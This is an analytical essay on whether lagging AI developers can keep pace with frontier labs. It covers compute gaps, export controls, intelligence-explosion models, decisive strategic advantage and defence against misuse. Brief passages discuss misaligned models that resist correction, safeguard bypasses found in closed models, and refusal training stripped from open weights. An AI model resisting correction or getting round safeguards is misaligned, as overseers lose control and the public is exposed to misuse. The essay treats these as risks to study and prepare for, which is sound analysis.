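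Stanford HAI's AI Index says that frontier systems are "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations". The ECI supports "a small number" but not clearly "increasingly", since two companies held first place in each of the three years. The Index's figures count notable models, which Epoch AI selects by hand using criteria that include historical importance and citations as well as performance. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together about 44% of the total. Releasing many notable models doesn't put a developer at the frontier. Alibaba released almost as many as Google that year but finished it eight and a half months behind.

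## Whether followers can keep pace with a compute gap

Followers have stayed within months of the frontier while spending far less on compute than the leaders. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asks whether greater efficiency can keep making up the difference. He argues that a new technique or leaked idea helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since equal gains leave the compute gap unchanged.

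### Innovating, copying and distilling

Ho considers three ways for a developer to get more out of limited compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put a follower ahead of the leaders, though copying and distilling might bring it close enough to try to overtake them.

Followers can more easily gamble on unusual designs, because they lose much less when a small training run fails than a leader does when a huge one fails. But Ho thinks leaders will probably find improvements faster because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Some techniques also work better at large scale. He notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. These ideas may not have needed much compute to discover, but he thinks it is significant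 that they came from companies with plenty of it.

Leaders copy followers too, by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Ho also cites a study in which a 10% rise in R&D at firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, but an effect that small gives little reason to expect copying to offset a tenfold gap.

Distillation favours followers more clearly, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Olmo 3, which was trained partly by distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons. Ho takes this as weak evidence that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

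He concludes that the three methods together probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models might.

### The case for keeping pace

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) estimated in February that open models were about six months behind closed ones and not catching up. He was surprised that the gap wasn't growing, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more compute and data. He suggests this may be because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute.

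Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about followers and argue that no technique stays secret forever. In their tests of agent work, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, though they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

A shortage of chips may also make followers more efficient. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that developers with plenty of chips sometimes waste them and have little incentive to design algorithms and infrastructure together. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, described a training method that made each token of data about twice as useful. Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI and now at Tencent, said that once someone proves a method works, Chinese teams can usually work it out within months. These remarks come from ChinaTalk's transcript, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

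Lambert adds that Chinese developers deliberately build on one another's work. This may help followers more than leaders, as Ho's argument requires. Suppose five followers each have a tenth of a leader's compute for experiments. If they publish everything and never repeat an experiment, together they do half as much experimental work as the leader, and each can use all of it. The leader can use it too, which raises its own total by half. Its advantage in experiments falls from tenfold to threefold, although each follower still has to pay for its own final training run.

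Followers repeat a lot of one another's work. In a transcript attributed to him, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complains that too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model, which spreads resources thin. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* notes that Liang has not confirmed the recording it is based on.

Other speakers at the Beijing summit were less hopeful. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder and chief scientist, said "our gap might still be widening" because most American models are closed and Chinese successes with open models can give a false impression. Lin said that serving existing commitments used most of his team's compute, while American companies put huge amounts into next-generation research. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he gave a Chinese company less than a 20%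 chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

### How large the gap is

Ho's tenfold gap is a round number. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Lin put America's overall compute advantage at 10-fold to 100-fold.

Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) has not yet published comparable figures for Chinese developers, so the table's last row uses minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting that Zhang describes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes when Zhang's article appeared.

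| Developer | Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 million to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 million to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 million to 0.70 million |
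| DeepSeek, July 2026 | About 20,000 | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI's compute capacity at the end of 2025 was therefore about 87 times what DeepSeek had seven months later. OpenAI used about half of its compute for R&D, and DeepSeek reportedly uses over 70% of its compute for training, so the ratio for research and training was closer to 60.

The gap in a single training run may be much smaller. According to the minutes, the largest models use about 800 billion parameters for each token. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, gives 104 billion for Kimi K3. The larger model would need about eight times as much compute to train on the same amount of data. Cunningham estimates that K3's pre-training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 35 trillion tokens. That is only slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier.

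Ho thinks the overall compute gap has probably not changed much, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat. He has little data on developers' total compute.

### What a steady lag implies

The lag formula from earlier, L = ln *R* / ln(*g* × *e*), shows how much efficiency matters at each compute gap. Suppose that each year compute grows fivefold and software progress is tenfold, so *g* × *e* is 50. The last column gives the efficiency advantage a follower would need to be only six months behind, roughly the lag that the best recent evidence suggests.

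| Compute gap (R) | Lag with equal efficiency | Advantage needed for a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 months | 1.4-fold |
| 20 | 9 months | 2.8-fold |
| 30 | 10 months | 4.2-fold |
| 60 | 13 months | 8.5-fold |
| 100 | 14 months | 14-fold |

At a tenfold compute gap, a follower needs almost no special advantage to stay six or seven months behind. The lag also stays constant if both sides' compute grows at the same rate. The formula therefore predicts the steady lag that surprised Lambert, so that lag is weak evidence that followers are overcoming their lack of compute. At the frontier's recent pace, the formula also gives a capability gap of about 8 ECI points, the same as Epoch AI's average gap for open-weight models in early 2026.

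If the compute gap is really 60-fold or more, followers must already be several times as efficient as leaders. Distillation and shared research could plausibly provide some of that advantage. The strength of the case for efficiency therefore depends on a compute ratio that nobody has measured well.

According to the minutes, DeepSeek believes it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, which is longer than the roughly seven months it lagged on the ECI in September. DeepSeek's estimate may account for weaknesses that public tests miss or models that the leaders have not released.

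### Spending and chips

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, as in the earlier example, a tenfold gap becomes nearly 30-fold in two years, and the follower's lag grows by about three months.

The leading developers have the money to keep expanding. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Epoch AI reports that the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the largest developers' growth.

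Followers are raising more money too, but the $27 billion that four Chinese developers raised in the first eight months of 2026 was little more than half of OpenAI's compute budget for the year. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion of that, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Information. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that in July, days after remarks attributed to Liang went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending a second round. According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not train a model with 800 billion active parameters even if it spent all its new money on compute.

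Chinese developers also have trouble buying chips, because American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% if Huawei's were at the top of its confidence interval and Nvidia's at the bottom.

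The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the chip. Huawei's memory supply should improve by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory is also growing. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Chinese chips can train large models, but they appear to be much slower than Nvidia's. The Chinese company Meituan says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips to train LongCat 2.0, a model that performs below the frontier. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips would take about 49 days to complete a pre-training run the size of K3's, while the same number of Nvidia GB300s could in theory complete it in about five. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training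 when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

Some chips reach China despite the export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this discrepancy as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent compute through the cloud.

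A change in American export policy could have a larger effect. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same peak computing speed as an H100, so these chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

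The leaders' growth will probably also slow eventually. OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a larger share of the world's compute, and once they use most of it, their compute cannot grow faster than the industry's total. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If everyone's compute grew at that rate, the compute gap would stay the same, but followers would lag somewhat longer because their compute would be growing more slowly.

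### Leaders that use AI for their own research

A leader could also pull ahead by using its models to do research, because it has better models than its followers and more chips to run them on. Ho expected this to matter within a few years, though in April 2026 he thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing".

Suppose AI research raises a leader's software progress to 20-fold a year while a follower stays at 10-fold, and both keep increasing their compute fivefold a year. The leader's advantage in effective compute then doubles every year, so a tenfold gap becomes 40-fold after two years. The leader would need to do research only 30% faster than the follower, not twice as fast, because progress compounds and the follower would achieve a 20-fold gain in 1.3 years.

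This would show up slowly in the lag. After two years, the lag would have risen only from 7 months to just under 10, because the leader would also have passed through each level of capability more quickly. The capability gap would have grown from about 8 ECI points to 13, and the follower would need more than 11 months to reach the level the leader had reached by then.

The evidence for such a change is mixed. OpenAI researchers have been using coding agents much more, but Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work in November 2026 and found that none met the standard it expects of employees. A model can speed up research without replacing a researcher, especially if it does most of the programming. However, faster programming will not help much if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

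Followers are using AI in the same way. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's first goal for each new model is to help build the next one. Followers can also buy access to many of the leaders' models. If a leader's software improves 20-fold a year and followers learn each new method six months later, the leader's software advantage stops growing at about 4.5-fold. AI research would cause lasting divergence only if the leader's discoveries became harder to copy or came too quickly for followers to use them in time.

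### Leaders that withhold their best models

Withholding a model prevents followers from training on its outputs or using it for research. If distillation currently makes a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute three times as efficient, losing access to distillation would nearly double the follower's lag. Lambert would expect a smaller effect, since he thinks distillation matters less now that models learn more through reinforcement learning. Followers might respond by raising more money, as DeepSeek reportedly did after Mythos.

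Leaders that withheld their models would also lose some of the sales that pay for their compute, so they are more likely to delay a model or sell it only to selected customers than to withhold every good model for years.

### The next two years

Lambert thinks the best open models will most likely stay 6 to 9 months behind. According to the minutes, DeepSeek aims to reduce its own lag to between three and six months. Ho thinks the compute gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in two or three years, given the shortage of chips. A lag of 6 to 10 months by late 2028 is therefore more plausible than parity, unless AI research speeds up the leaders considerably.

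| Evidence by late 2028 | Favours followers keeping pace | Favours divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests of long tasks | Under 6 months | Over 10 months |
| ECI gap between the frontier and the best follower | 8 points or less | 12 points or more |
| Followers' compute | Grows as fast as the leaders' | Grows much more slowly |
| Next new kind of model | Followers match it within about 5 months | Followers need a year or more |
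| AI research | Followers get similar gains from models they can use | Leaders speed up and followers do not |

A short lag would support Ho's opponents most strongly if the compute gap had grown in the meantime. If export controls loosened and Chinese developers bought millions of Nvidia chips, the lag could shrink even if their relative efficiency did not improve.

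## Whether lagging systems matter after transformative AI arrives

A follower that stays the same number of months behind can still fall much further behind in capability if progress at the frontier speeds up. If AI made research ten times as fast, four months would bring as much progress as 40 months did before. GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 were released about 39 months apart, so a leader and a follower four months apart would differ roughly as much as those two models do.

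A follower that far behind might not matter. But a weak system could still do great harm if it had crossed the relevant capability threshold, and its owner might have something the leader needed.

### Whether the lag would stay the same

The tenfold example assumes that the lag stays at four months when research speeds up. Suppose the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year today and a follower is four months, or about 5 points, behind. The table shows three ways the next year could go.

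| Who speeds up tenfold | Lag after a year | Capability gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both, and the follower learns new methods ten times as fast | 12 days | 5 points |
| Both, but the follower still needs four months to reproduce each advance | 4 months | 47 points |
| Only the leader | 11 months | 131 points |

Nobody has tested the index over gains this large, so the points are useful only for comparing the rows. The comparison shows that faster progress alone doesn't leave a follower behind.

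Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one group could come to dominate even if AI changed the world gradually, like a much faster industrial revolution. He later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because a lead measured in months shrinks automatically when everyone's progress speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration is therefore almost as hard as stretching it to 30 years at a constant pace.

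The correction matters less if the leader makes most of the progress itself and keeps it secret. A follower's delays also may not all shrink in proportion. AI could help a follower design a model in days, but the follower might still wait months for chips.

### When AI does the AI research

A leader might also pull away without any new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do all the work of AI research, from choosing experiments to training the next model. A developer could run an enormous number of copies of such a system on the chips used to train it. The copies would speed up their own research by finding better software, which would make them more capable or let the same chips run more of them. Forethought uses the term *software intelligence explosion* for progress that keeps accelerating in this way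 on a fixed stock of hardware.

Diminishing returns work against an acceleration in AI progress, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In Forethought's simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months.

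The *returns to research effort*, *r*, measure which force is stronger. They are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the amount of research rises in step with software, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The table below uses the same formula to show how a lead changes when the leader automates its research four months before the follower does. The two have equal computing power, and the first doubling takes 30 days. The follower makes no progress until its own AI takes over, and it never learns anything from the leader.

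| Returns (*r*) | Each doubling compared with the last | Leader's software advantage after 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | The same | 16-fold | 16-fold |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 20-fold | 145-fold |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 85-fold | Infinite on paper after 5.5 months |

If *r* is 0.7, the head start is large at first but mostly fades within a year, whereas if *r* is just above 1, it keeps growing. Physical limits would eventually stop an explosion, but nobody knows how far those limits are above the capabilities of the first automated researchers.

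Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate uses the number of researchers in the field as a rough measure of effort, and it covers training efficiency, not the efficiency of running a model. Central estimates for four other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that some estimates for AI software are above 1 and others below, and that some assume only threefold progress a year. Using his own guess of tenfold would about double the estimates that assume threefold.

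In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI argues that a single *r* obscures a second requirement. Models like Forethought's imply that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold up research, while improving capability alone means the same chips have to cover more tasks.

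An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval: 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval: 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency progress, which researchers have struggled to estimate precisely, accounts for more of his uncertainty than all other inputs combined.

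### Chips as a brake

Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments and train new models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well research labour can replace computing power, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the main model, labour replaces computing power easily. In the other, experiments have to grow along with frontier models, so extra labour achieves little without extra chips. The data are too limited to show which model is right.

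Ho leans towards thinking that limited compute will prevent an explosion. If past gains came largely from using a few techniques at ever larger scale, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could not repeat those gains. He still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Better data, including better training environments, might get around the limit.

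Forethought argues that the compute bottleneck loosens as progress continues, because more efficient software also reduces the compute needed for experiments and training runs. In an informal note, two METR researchers (2026) list possible shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

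Tadepalli's 49% estimate leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which probably makes it too high. It also assumes that a developer gets no new chips, which makes it too low. It is reasonable to treat an explosion as a serious possibility, but not to rely on any particular probability. If chips are the limit, the leader will keep whatever advantage its larger supply gives it, much as it does now, and there will be no reason to expect followers to become irrelevant.

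### From a research lead to dominance

In the extreme outcome, one actor gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called in 2014 a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technology and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Followers would then matter only if the dominant actor let them.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and produce new weapons of mass destruction. If that progress took five years, a four-month lead would equal nearly seven years of progress at the old pace. That is a large military advantage, but it might not protect the leader from a rival's nuclear weapons. For that, the leader would need a longer lead, or one that kept growing.

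Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a way to dominate without fighting. Countries' relative sizes stay the same while all of them grow at one steady rate. If AI can turn output into more workers and machines, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where *Y₀* is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another. By the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 11.

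Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The leader would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else together. Forethought considers that possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. But no country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would also hurt the leader.

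Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can adopt what the leader discovers, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. The leader's AI would also need factories, raw materials and human workers, most of which are in other countries. If American AI showed German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a single company is less likely to manage this than a country, but doesn't dismiss the possibility.

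Followers might lose some of the main ways they have learned what leaders do. A reader's comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that once AI systems do all the research, no employee will know the secrets, so none can leak them or take them to another job. The leader's systems might also be much harder to hack. Both changes depend on the AI systems keeping secrets reliably.

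*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines the same possibility without requiring an explosion. It models two blocs that earn money from AI and reinvest it. RAND argues that if this feedback is strong enough, the follower can never catch up, whatever policies it adopts. According to a summary of the paper, the model compares incomes, not military power, and leaves out alliances and third countries. The model therefore gives a reason to take early leads seriously, but it can't show that a poorer follower would be harmless.

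### Harms that need only a fixed level of capability

Once a follower's model can guide a novice through making a weapon, it is dangerous no matter how far ahead the leader is.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know how close anyone is to human-level AI can watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. One that wants to stop people from using AI to attack a power grid has to restrict a capability that gets cheaper every year and eventually runs on a gaming computer.

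The developer of a dangerous model may not be near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small, specialised model of how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone design a weapon. DeepMind trained its first AlphaFold with about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

General-purpose open-weight models already have some worrying skills and few safeguards. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test. AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested, and notes that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse.

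Another organisation, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can fix these weaknesses and cut off abusive users. None of these tests measured actual attacks, but they show that someone who wanted to misuse an open-weight model would meet few obstacles in the model itself.

### More lineages, more chances of failure

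A model can also be dangerous without anyone misusing it. A *misaligned* model, which pursues goals its developer did not intend, might resist correction if it is capable enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Every developer that automates its research would take that risk.

Suppose each lineage has a 5% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned system, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of ten lineages does so is

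1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Real lineages are not independent, because developers share data, methods and sometimes model outputs. The table compares three assumptions, each with a 5% risk of failure for any one lineage. In the middle column, a flaw common to every lineage has a 2.5% chance of causing failure, and the rest of the risk is independent.

| Number of lineages | Independent | Partly shared | Entirely shared |
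|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

Sharing methods lowers the chance that at least one lineage fails, but makes it more likely that many fail together. If the flaw is entirely shared, there is still a 5% chance that all ten systems are misaligned, which would leave no aligned system to help contain them.

The 5% figure is an illustration, and a developer rushing to catch up might run a much higher risk. The calculation also treats every failure as equally harmful. A follower's misaligned system might be too weak to do much harm if the leader has better systems, just as an attempt to misuse the follower's model might fail. Extra lineages therefore increase the danger most when the followers are close to the frontier or when attack is easier than defence.

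### What the owner of a lagging system can still do

Even a much weaker developer gives customers an alternative, which limits what the leader can charge as long as the weaker system is good enough for the work. In Forethought's German example, a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, whereas if several competed, most of the gains might go to the factory owners. Countries that supply chips, machines or raw materials also have something to trade for access to the leader's AI.

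A follower that publishes its weights gives up control of them, but its model can then run on far more chips than the follower owns. Theft has a similar effect. Pilz and colleagues warn that governments, competitors or terrorist groups could steal a developer's weights. A thief might choose a follower over the leader if the follower's weights are less well guarded.

A government could also seize several lagging developers and combine them. The earlier lag formula, assuming fivefold growth in compute and tenfold software progress a year, puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute seven months behind. Five such developers combined would have half the leader's compute, and their lag would fall to about two months once they had trained a model together. Merging their staff and chips would take time, so two months is a lower bound rather than a forecast, but a government frightened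 by another country's progress could still try.

### Defending against weaker models

The harm a lagging system can do depends on the *offence-defence balance*, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to protect everyone else. Even if their models were no better, leaders could run more copies or run them faster.

Using leading models to defend against weaker ones should work best in cybersecurity. A leader's model can search for software flaws before a weaker model finds them, and one fix can protect every computer that runs the program. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that a system able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Henry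 Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

The main weakness of cyber defence, as Papadatos points out, is that finding a flaw is much quicker than getting everyone to fix it. AISI's simulated attacks don't measure how serious this weakness is, because the simulated networks have no active defenders. The results may overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company, but many hospitals and small businesses are not well protected.

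The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes AI that learns what normal activity looks like, flags anything unusual and acts to contain it. The proposal covers designs for dangerous DNA as well as fraud and computer attacks. Detecting a design before anyone makes it would help, but defence is much harder once a disease is spreading.

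Pilz and colleagues doubt that superior AI would be enough to defend against biological attacks. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. If it did, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the treatment. Attackers also need materials and practical skill, so screening DNA orders or controlling laboratory services could prevent some attacks however capable the attacker's model was. Having the best AI therefore helps defenders less than it does in cybersecurity, and ordinary public health measures matter more.

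### Ceilings, adoption and stopping others

A ceiling on useful capability would help followers and could make defence harder. Once a follower's model is about as good as any model can be at planning a particular attack, the leader has no better model to defend with, and the outcome depends on whether that domain favours attack or defence. But the leader would reach the ceiling first. If a software explosion stopped at physical limits, followers might get equally good AI only after the leader had used its head start to gain control.

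How much the leader can do with that head start depends on how quickly AI is adopted. A new model can be ready for millions of users in a day, but factories, power stations and weapons take much longer to build. If the leader needs two years to turn better AI into military or economic power and followers get similar AI after six months, the leader will lose much of its advantage before it can use it. Slow adoption also hurts defenders, since a hospital that takes two years to replace its software gets little protection from a six-month lead.

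A leader could try to prevent others from developing dangerous systems, but this would take a lot of effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That effort was easier because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner compares AI to a world in which bombs needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large piece of land.

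Controls on large computing clusters might work for longer, because training a frontier model still takes many chips. Toner considers export controls more promising for limiting the number of frontier developers than for keeping weaker models from criminals. A leader could therefore keep its lead without making lagging systems safe.

Other states might also stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposals Toner discusses, describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any country that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. A rival would not need frontier AI to make that threat. It is uncertain whether a rival would act in time, especially if the decisive progress came from software that outsiders could not see.

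### The lag as time to prepare

While a dangerous capability exists only in a leader's closed models, people can prepare for its spread. Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*. It starts when researchers can clearly predict the capability and ends when it becomes widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define the aim of such preparation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that preparation becomes more important as the number of developers grows, because restricting what everyone builds gets harder and also blocks beneficial uses.

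AISI applies the idea to cyber skills, where it measured open-weight models trailing by 4 to 7 months, and calls that lag "preparation time" for defenders. If the same lag applied to the sudden improvements AISI saw in April 2026, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. That is not a forecast, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's general test results in November give defenders little reason to assume they have much longer.

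Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of particularly dangerous capabilities, and researchers can get better at predicting them. If testers recognise a danger three months before a frontier model has it, and open-weight models follow six months later, defenders have nine months instead of six. Toner offers examples of what they could do with the time, while stressing that she is not an expert in either field:

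- help operators of power grids and other critical systems improve their security, and build the best available AI into widely used defensive software;
- plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack;
- screen orders for DNA, monitor diseases more closely and stockpile protective equipment;
- develop vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

Most of these measures don't require frontier AI, so the buffer can help even where better models give defenders little advantage. But people have to fund and organise them before an attack has shown that they are needed.

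Faster AI research could leave defenders too little time to prepare. If research became ten times as fast for the leader and followers alike, a nine-month buffer would shrink to 27 days, while hospitals would still need as long as ever to replace their software. If only the leader sped up, followers would reach the dangerous capability on their old schedule, and defenders would have the original buffer and much better tools. That would make misuse by followers easier to manage, but it would also bring the leader much closer to a decisive strategic advantage and make domination by the leader more likely.

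Toner is not confident that preparation would prevent a catastrophe if several threats arrived within a few years. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous, without frontier models having shown the danger first. She does not propose adaptation as a solution to AI that escapes human control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans.
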